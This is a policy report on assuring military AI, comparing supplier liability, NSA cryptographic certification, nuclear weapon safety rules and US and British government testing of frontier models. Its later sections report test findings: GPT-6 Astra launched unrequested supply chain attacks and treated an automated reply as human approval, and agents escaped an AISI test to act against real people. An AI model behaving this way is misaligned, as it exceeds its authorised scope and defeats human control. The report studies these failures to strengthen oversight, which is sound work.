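Competition weakens the argument about prices, because a company with an unsafe product cannot easily add the cost of its lawsuits to its price if the Pentagon can buy from a rival that faces fewer. This should restrain prices reasonably well for language models, which the Pentagon can now buy from several suppliers. The restraint would be weak for Maven's platform, because Palantir has no rival ready to take over and could probably raise its price. Even then, the higher price would give the Pentagon some idea of what the product's failures cost, whereas at present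 a foreign family's loss hardly appears in anyone's accounts.

The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to keep good test records and act on them before anything goes wrong, because it may one day have to explain them to a jury. Government testers can create some of the same pressure, but the Pentagon has made deep cuts to its independent testing office. If the threat of lawsuits is also removed, the remaining pressures are companies' concern for their reputation and fear of losing the next contract, and neither works well when the failures are secret.

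Protecting suppliers from lawsuits makes sense for choices that officials actually made with knowledge of the facts, but much less sense for training faults that only the supplier could have found. Congress could write that distinction into law for AI by giving a supplier the Boyle defense only if it gave government testers its complete failure records before delivery and after each update. A supplier that did so would have little to fear from a jury, and the officer with four minutes to decide would at least have had a chance to learn which kinds of buildings the model got wrong.

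## Government-run assurance for cryptography and nuclear weapons

The US government already keeps the final judgment on the cryptography that protects its secrets and on nuclear weapons, although companies do much of the work in both fields. Officials write the standards, have access to the underlying data, and can reject a product or stop an operation even if the contractor considers it safe. Both regimes are slow and have had serious failures.

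### The NSA's authority over cryptography

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is the National Manager for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The first President Bush created the role in a 1990 directive. In June 2026, under President Trump, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced that directive and a 2022 memorandum that had extended the role.

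A director who sees a serious threat to such a system can order the agency responsible to take any lawful action to protect it, even if a contractor runs the system. The Committee on National Security Systems sets standing rules, and agencies must obey its directives. Its members include the NSA and the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government.

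The NSA has the most control over cryptography. It designs, builds, tests and delivers keys and codes. It also approves security equipment, including some it developed itself, which it cannot assess independently. Other agencies may test the cryptography on their own systems, but few could match the expertise of the NSA, whose experts also break foreign codes and so know how attackers work.

Codebreaking also gives the NSA a reason to want some products to be weak. In 2006 NIST published a civilian standard that included a random-number generator the NSA had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. Leaked NSA documents added to the suspicion that the NSA had done this in 2013, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. This is not evidence that the NSA leaves flaws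 in equipment that guards American secrets, but an intelligence agency that tests a widely used AI model might likewise prefer to exploit a flaw rather than report it to the developer.

### The route for commercial products

The NSA's policy is to consider commercial products first for handling classified information, through a program called Commercial Solutions for Classified, and to use government-built equipment where commercial products don't meet the need. An older Pentagon rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *DCAS-1 Acquisition Standards*, required government-built security products to be checked by the NSA or through a process it had approved, while commercial ones could qualify through recognized outside testing programs.

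The NSA publishes designs that protect classified data with two independent layers of encryption instead of relying on any single commercial product. An attacker has to defeat both layers. The deputy national manager, a senior NSA official, approves each design. Customers build their systems from listed products and must register the systems with the NSA.

To get onto the list, a product must first pass an evaluation overseen by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a program within the NSA. NIAP works with industry to write a protection profile for each type of product, which sets out what the product must do and how a laboratory must test it. The vendor submits its product to an accredited commercial laboratory, then NIAP reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate (NSA, 2023). In *US NIAP Overview*, NIAP director Rolf (2025) counted 52 profiles and 81 evaluations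 in fiscal 2024, nearly half of them of network devices.

Samsung's Galaxy phones running Android 16 went through this process. The vendor drafts a "security target", which states the security functions it claims for the product. A laboratory, in this case Gossamer, tests those claims and writes a report for NIAP to check. Google released Android 16 in June 2025, and Samsung adapted it for its phones. According to NSA's *CSfC Components List*, the phones completed validation on February 25, 2026, about eight months after Google's release. Google's Pixel phones completed it for Android 15 in April 2025, six months after they received that version. Those periods include the companies' preparation, so the evaluations were shorter. The list doesn't include starting dates or fees.

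The NSA also approved the phones' built-in encryption and Samsung's separate file encryption as two independent layers. It used to require a different manufacturer for each layer. It now allows one manufacturer to supply both if the manufacturer shows that the two products have significantly different code and that its supply chain is no riskier than two separate ones. The manufacturer must also document how far the products share development teams and cryptographic libraries.

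The vendor pays the laboratory, which gives it the same conflict of interest as Kratos, Microsoft's cloud assessor, but NIAP leaves it less room to be lenient. The profile prescribes particular tests, so a laboratory cannot pass a product just because its documents describe it accurately. According to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP*, each laboratory must also complete an evaluation under NIAP's oversight every year, and NIAP gives it points for any problems it finds.

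The vendor must patch any vulnerability found in testing if a patch exists, according to *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, a summary by the testing firm atsec. If a fix will take longer, the vendor may need to submit a plan with a timeline. For classified use, the vendor also signs an agreement with the NSA to fix later vulnerabilities promptly.

Passing does not guarantee a place on the NSA's list. The agency also considers the vendor's supply chain, foreign ownership, record of fixing flaws and the proposed use, and it decides product by product. Such a refusal is much narrower than the designation the Pentagon used against Anthropic, because it does not affect the vendor's other products or customers.

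### Delays and gaps in commercial testing

GAO's 2006 audit *Information Assurance* found that independent testing had benefits but that NIAP's process faced "considerable challenges" and was not a complete solution. One reason is that the tests cover the features a vendor claims, so a firewall can block everything its maker promised and still have a flaw elsewhere.

Certificates can also go out of date while they are still valid. The laboratory tested one virtual Cisco firewall on the NSA's list with version 7.0 of the VMware software it runs on. The NSA now tells customers to run the firewall on version 8.0, which the certificate does not cover, and to file a request to deviate from the tested configuration.

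New technology takes even longer. In August 2024, NIST published its main standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In March 2025, Rolf expected certified products to reach users starting in late fiscal 2026, about two years after the standards came out. NIAP first had to add the new algorithms to its profiles, and vendors had to build products that met them.

### Laboratories that the government owns and contractors run

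Three national laboratories design American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts, including the safety switches. The government owns all three, but contractors manage them and employ the scientists. A subsidiary of Honeywell, for example, runs Sandia. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, oversees the contractors.

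The U.S. Department of Energy's current order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), approved in August, requires at least two independent measures for every credible chain of events that could cause an unintended nuclear detonation. Each measure must be able to interrupt the chain. Designers should eliminate a hazard if they can, control it with engineering if they cannot, and use procedures only where engineering won't work. An operation that lacks the second measure but is safe for some other reason needs approval from the department's under secretary for nuclear security.

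An NNSA manager authorizes each operation with a nuclear explosive, such as taking a weapon apart, based on independent reviews. Another federal official, the chief of defense nuclear safety, oversees the evaluations. Contractors also have "the authority and responsibility to disallow" an operation they consider unsafe.

In the nuclear program, refusing unsafe work is part of a contractor's job. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a similar judgment about Claude's reliability. But a nuclear contractor has authority over the handling of weapons, not over the president's decision to use one, so that authority is no precedent for Anthropic's refusal to allow lawful surveillance.

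### The numerical limits

The U.S. Department of Energy sets these limits for new and refurbished weapons:

| Situation | Event | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions | Premature nuclear detonation | One in a million for each accident or exposure |
| Conventional explosive set off at a single point | Nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT | One in a million |

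The limits on premature detonation apply before the weapon receives the signals and other inputs that operate its safety devices for intended use. The Energy Department treats all the limits in the table as its position when it negotiates a weapon's required characteristics with the Pentagon. Under an older Defense Department manual, the Pentagon sets the limits and the Energy Department implements them.

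The wording of the limits matters as much as the numbers. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that by the late 1960s officials were using figures that could refer to one weapon or the whole stockpile, and to one year or a weapon's lifetime. Some figures assumed that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of having one. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, resolved the ambiguity in 1968 with definitions that are essentially still in use. An AI supplier's promise of "99 percent accuracy" is similarly ambiguous if it doesn't state whether the figure is per image, per building or per strike.

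A stockpile of 4,000 weapons, each exactly at the limit for normal conditions, would have about a 4 in a million chance of an accidental detonation over the weapons' lifetimes. The total risk from accidents can't be calculated from the accident limit alone, because it also depends on how many accidents happen. The United States had more than 30 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960.

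### Supporting a claim that no full test could prove

Engineers would have to put weapons through about three million accidents without a detonation to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a weapon detonates in fewer than one accident in a million. The United States has not conducted an underground nuclear test since 1992. Weaver, a Sandia engineer giving his own views, explains that real accidents are far too rare to provide the missing data, and that no two are alike.

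In the late 1960s, Sandia set up a safety department that studied how parts behave in fires and crashes. The results shocked even its own engineers. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, circuit boards could melt and connect the wrong points, and an impact could force a switch closed. The department displayed the burned parts in a room to show managers and Pentagon visitors what had gone wrong.

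Its solution was to base the safety claim on a few simple parts whose failures engineers could understand. A metal barrier surrounds the components needed for detonation and keeps stray electricity out. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through the barrier only after receiving a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently.

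A long enough fire could destroy both the barrier and the switch, so the weapon also has a weak link, a component that detonation requires and that is built to fail at a temperature well below the one that would destroy the barrier. By the time electricity can get past the barrier, the weapon can no longer detonate. This design works without anyone having to predict exactly how the plane will crash.

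Engineers then combine the probabilities. If two safety subsystems each fail once in 1,000 accidents and their failures are independent, both will fail in one accident in a million. With three such subsystems, the rate falls to one in a billion. Showing a one-in-a-million rate directly would take about three million trials, but testing the subsystems separately takes only about 3,000 trials for each. Burning a switch in a test also costs much less than burning a weapon. The laboratories also use computer models of whole weapons, which they check against physical tests of parts and larger assemblies.

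The chance that both subsystems fail in an accident is one in a million only if their failures are independent. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that an accident has some feature nobody thought of, which defeats both at once. The chance that both fail is then about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit, even though each subsystem passed its own tests. The NSA examines shared code in its two layers of encryption for the same reason.

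Weaver acknowledges that future accidents or studies may reveal gaps in what engineers know, and that engineers in the 1950s also believed their designs were safe. No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but that record is weak evidence that the weapons meet a limit of one in a million. The engineers' understanding of how the parts fail is better evidence.

### Close calls and slow improvements

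An accidental nuclear detonation nearly occurred on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. According to a later memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. Jones also found that aircraft had carried other weapons with the same kind of switch already on, because of shorted wires or human error.

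Even after Sandia's engineers understood the problem, the government took decades to fix it. Weaver reports that both the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for expensive changes to existing weapons, so most got the new safety design only when the government replaced or modernized them. In 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended the design, only half the stockpile had it. The military had also resisted some earlier safety devices because every added switch might stop a weapon from working when needed, and it objects to AI models that refuse requests for a similar reason.

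Cost still limits how much engineers can improve safety. When Weaver was writing, the program to modernize the B61 bomb was costing billions of dollars and included new strong and weak links, but officials had shelved more substantial safety proposals because of their cost and development time. The laboratories also lost much of their experience between the early 1990s, when they stopped designing new weapons, and the mid-2000s. Engineers working on the W76-1 warhead then had to find out why their predecessors had made certain choices.

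Contractors have failed as well. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, a contractor-run plant in Tennessee, and reached the building where the plant stores bomb-grade uranium. Federal inspectors who later examined the site's security found a copy of their test for the guards, with the answers, in a patrol car.

### Rival reviewers and the report to the president

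Congress requires an assessment of every type of nuclear weapon each year. Under the US Code, the heads of the laboratories each assess the weapons their laboratory is responsible for, and so does the head of US Strategic Command, which would use them. Each laboratory must set up a red team that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge its assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore have designed competing weapons for decades, so their experts know what to look for in each other's work.

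The head of NNSA can also order a deeper review, in which experts from one design laboratory evaluate a warhead designed by the other. The reviewers can see all monitoring data and all results from past underground tests. They do their own calculations and experiments instead of checking the first laboratory's summary. This sharing is possible because the government controls the data. AI companies would probably never show their training data and model weights to a competitor.

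The laboratory heads and the commander submit their reports by December 1. They must state whether the country needs an underground nuclear test to resolve a problem, and disclose anything that makes it harder for them to judge the weapons. By February 1 the secretaries of defense and energy must give the president every report "without change", though they may add comments. The president is supposed to forward the reports to Congress by March 15. If the president does not, the laboratory heads and the commander brief the defense committees directly.

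The red teams are not fully independent. They submit their findings to the head of the laboratory they are criticizing, and the president receives only that person's summary. The University of California also has a stake in both the company that runs Los Alamos and the one that runs Livermore. Because the reports are classified, the public cannot judge how rigorously the reviewers challenge the laboratories.

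### What could work for AI models

The reporting rules would be the easiest to copy, because they don't depend on any theory of how a weapon or a model fails. Congress could require testers' reports on an AI system to reach the secretary of defense and the armed services committees unchanged, including any statement that the supplier withheld data. Testers would have to report after each major model update, since a yearly report could describe a model the military no longer uses.

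NIAP-style testing would suit the equipment and software around a model better than the model itself. Testing a phone takes six to eight months, which is far too slow for the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. But login controls, user logs and the storage of model weights change less often, and officials can write exact requirements for them. A laboratory testing against a good protection profile would very likely have caught the missing user logs on the Army's battlefield network.

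A profile for the model would be much harder to write. Officials can specify what a firewall must block, but they can't list every correct answer to an intelligence question. The NSA's program can extend a product's certificate after a maintenance update, whereas a retrained model may behave differently on any task. Testers could rerun a secret set of questions on each new version, but the results would support a claimed error rate of perhaps one in 1,000, not one in a million.

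A military also could not reach a failure rate of one in a million by having two models check each other. Suppose each model misses one ambulance in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But developers often train models on similar data, so both may miss the same muddy or half-hidden ambulance. If the second model misses half of the ambulances that the first misses, both will miss one in 200.

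The strong link could be more useful, because it does not depend on the reliability of whatever sends the signal. A drone could have a release circuit that stays locked until an operator sends a code that is not stored in the drone's software. Engineers could test that circuit without understanding the drone's AI model. The circuit would prevent the model from firing on its own, but it would not prevent a person from approving the wrong target.

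The rule about two independent measures might reduce that risk too. Adding reviewers does little good if they all work from the same wrong entry, like the outdated one for the school in Minab. An independent check there would have been a recent satellite image, examined by an analyst who had not seen the old label. Such checks take staff and time. A commander could be required to get a senior official's approval to proceed without one, as the Energy Department requires when a nuclear operation lacks its second safeguard.

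## Government testing of frontier models in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain each have a civilian government body that tests frontier models, often before their public release. The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither sells models, so both are closer to being independent assessors than most of the organizations that check AI for the Pentagon. But they depend on developers for early access, and neither has a formal role in deciding what the Pentagon buys.

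### What CAISSI tests

CAISSI started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and later CAISSI. In May 2026, while still called CAISI, it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

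Under these agreements, developers give the center new models before release, and its staff can keep testing them afterward. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, because safeguards would hide some of what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

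The tests focus on national security risks, such as whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. They don't establish whether a model is fit for a particular military job.

### A small office and the White House

By November 2026 the center had an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

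The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, now also runs CAISI.

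The center stopped publishing its assessments in June after officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to halt them while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements. In July, however, Britain's AISI published one joint assessment with the center, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

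The halt worried some members of the president's party. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

There is a reasonable case for moving the center closer to the president. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

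Events earlier in 2026 support that argument. The center seems to have tested the technology only days before the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But Transformer reports that the findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Nobody in government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. Its experts might achieve more if they attended those advisers' meetings.

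Closeness might also bring the center more money. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the center $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million.

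Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The ban on publishing makes this worry much more serious, because if a presidential adviser softened a finding, outsiders could not compare it with the original. A law requires that the yearly reports by the heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories reach the president unchanged, but CAISSI's staff have no such protection.

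### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed the order that prompted the halt. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main role to the NSA, which also approves encryption for secret data.

Trump told the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

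The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

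An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it because he feared it would slow the United States in its race with China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. It also means the testers have to fit their work into the companies' schedules.

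Developers can refuse early access but not the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA bases its decision on a benchmark that a company "can't see or contest". The NSA may not even tell the developer the result.

The administration can also put pressure on companies that decline voluntary testing. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists federal contracts, research money and export controls as possible ways to do so, though officials have not confirmed any such conditions. The government has imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, so it does not rely on voluntary testing alone.

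The companies also have influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and asked that the government not interfere with developers' comparison tests on versions of a model during development. The White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. The request may have been sensible, but nobody outside the process can judge it because the government has not released the framework.

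It is also unclear how much testing has taken place under the order. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

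### The exemption for open-weight models

On August 4, officials told American companies that the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes this as a setback for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, also offers open models.

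The exemption is partly practical, because a Chinese company is unlikely to send the NSA an unreleased model. Once an open-weight model is released, the NSA can download and test it without permission, which is why the British and American testers could assess Kimi K3. However, early warning is especially valuable for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model from its servers but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one.

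The gap in ability between open and closed models is also narrowing. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model could reach by summer a threshold that a closed model crossed in January, and the program would not examine the open model before release.

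### How much needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. Attackers could use them to improve their own tools, and leaked questions would inflate models' scores. An opinion column in Semafor says the program's real value may be early knowledge of what new models can do in offensive operations, which no government would want to publish. The column also argues that there is probably little to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

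The same column acknowledges that a secret approval process for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence. A hospital that hears the government tested a model can't learn which tests the NSA ran or what counted as a good result. A small developer can't tell whether the NSA applied the same threshold to a larger rival.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA is in a position to catch its mistakes, because the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, to assess models before the NSA makes the final decision. The centers' staff already have clearances and do not depend on developers for money.

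A second team with clearances can check the work without publishing anything, which is a good answer to the argument for secrecy. The second check would take time out of a 30-day window, though the two teams could work in parallel.

The public could still learn more about the program. Five Democratic senators asked in August for an unclassified account of it with a classified annex. The unclassified part could cover which agencies are involved, what types of ability they test and how developers can appeal, without helping hackers much. The test questions and the weaknesses they exposed could go in the annex.

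### No result binds the Pentagon

The order does not require the Pentagon to wait for a test or abide by the result. A program office can buy a model that neither CAISSI nor the NSA has examined, or one that did badly. In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, but neither the order nor NSPM-11 makes the civilian tests part of that judgment, at least as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them.

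Making these results binding would be difficult anyway, because a high score on a hacking test is a warning to a hospital but may recommend the model to a military cyber unit. The NSA both tests models and uses them. It has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and for finding weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. The NSA, which judged Anthropic by what the model could do, got an exemption for this work while the Pentagon, of which it is part, was treating the company as a supply chain risk because of a contract dispute.

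Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November that would make the reviews mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access for 30 days, or up to 60 if it needs an extension. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

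The bill would give the government a power it lacks, but the reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, not how often a model proposes the wrong building as a target. The Pentagon would still depend on its program offices and on DOT&E, its downsized testing office, to measure that.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI does similar work to CAISSI with far more money. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff, but it puts CAISSI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. Both comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

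Access is voluntary in Britain too. AISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft under partnerships that it negotiates with each company, and it has no direct power to regulate them. It has nonetheless had more effect on their products than CAISSI has. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI. This may understate the American contribution, since CAISSI might report some findings only in secret.

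AISI is also close to the center of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. AISI has still kept publishing. The British example therefore supports moving CAISSI nearer the White House, but not the ban on publication.

But JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on military AI, gives AISI no role, so a British commander has no more assurance than an American one that the government has tested the model inside a military tool.

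### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on September 28. AISI wanted to know whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of a security task it was given. The whole test ran in a simulation, with the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking switched off.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, though nobody had asked for one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, it must have run each at least 48 times to get those percentages. At 48 runs each, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3. If the runs were independent, chance would produce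 a gap that wide less than 1 percent of the time.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

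That behavior matters for military use because rules on human control assume that a request for permission reaches a person who can refuse it. A system that asks for permission and then accepts a machine's answer would follow the required procedure without giving a person control over the decision.

The percentages do not predict how the released product behaves, because the test deliberately left out OpenAI's filters, which are supposed to stop such attacks. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and acted differently than it would have on a real network. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single figure, though newer models may also be better at detecting a simulation.

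The American public learned all this about an American model from a British government agency.

### What testers need from companies

Government testers depend on companies in several ways, most of all for access to models. A developer decides which version to supply and how long before release. Under a voluntary agreement, it could offer less access after a result it disliked. Neither government has published evidence that a developer has done so, and OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more money and support. But a testing center that relies on developers for both access and political support has reason to avoid antagonizing them.

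Government testers and AI companies also share a small pool of experts. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American center under Biden, later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. Kratsios told Congress that the people the center needs could easily earn more in industry. Former employees of AI companies know where to look for faults, so barring the center from hiring them would make it much weaker.

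Some of the tests also come from companies. Scale AI, which has also done testing under contract for the Pentagon, worked with the American center on a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. At that size, a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. The benchmark can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, but two models with scores a few points apart may have the same ability.

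AISI also hires outside experts. It has done research with Irregular, the firm that ran some of the tests from which models escaped in 2026. It worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, on its newest practice network, Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. In results published on December 1, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

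The typical successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so a government with a small budget can afford to repeat such tests. Designing them is harder, and even with help from two expert organizations, a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The network also had no human defenders, and its designers had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. AISI disclosed these limits, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

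A more serious mistake allowed models in another AISI test to reach the outside world. AISI was comparing an old practice network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs, when agents took what it describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In its first account, AISI argued that it exists to uncover this kind of behavior in controlled evaluations. That argument is only partly convincing, because the evaluation was evidently not controlled well enough. AISI later published a list of changes to its security and an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply chain attack.

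A model can therefore still escape from tests that government runs itself, but one agency is then responsible for the failure. AISI has publicly explained this failure.

### Apollo's proposal for the Pentagon

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behavior, proposed that the Pentagon add such tests to the existing test plans for its purchasing programs. The tests would come under two of the Pentagon's own AI principles, reliability and governability. Reliability means that a system works safely and effectively within its defined uses, and governability means that people can detect unintended behavior and shut the system down.

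A program office could apply both principles to an agent that manages supplies on a military network. Testers would give it a task with clear limits and a shortcut that breaks them, and count how often it took the shortcut. They would then order it to stop halfway through the task and check whether it did. They would have to read the full record of its actions, because an agent can do something forbidden and still complete its task correctly.

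The proposal has a practical advantage over the June order because the results would go to the people deciding whether to buy the system, as part of a process they already have to follow. It would also test the model in its intended job. But Apollo is a private evaluator and could win business if the Pentagon adopted its idea. The Pentagon could hire Apollo to help design the tests and have government staff write the final versions, run them and keep the records.
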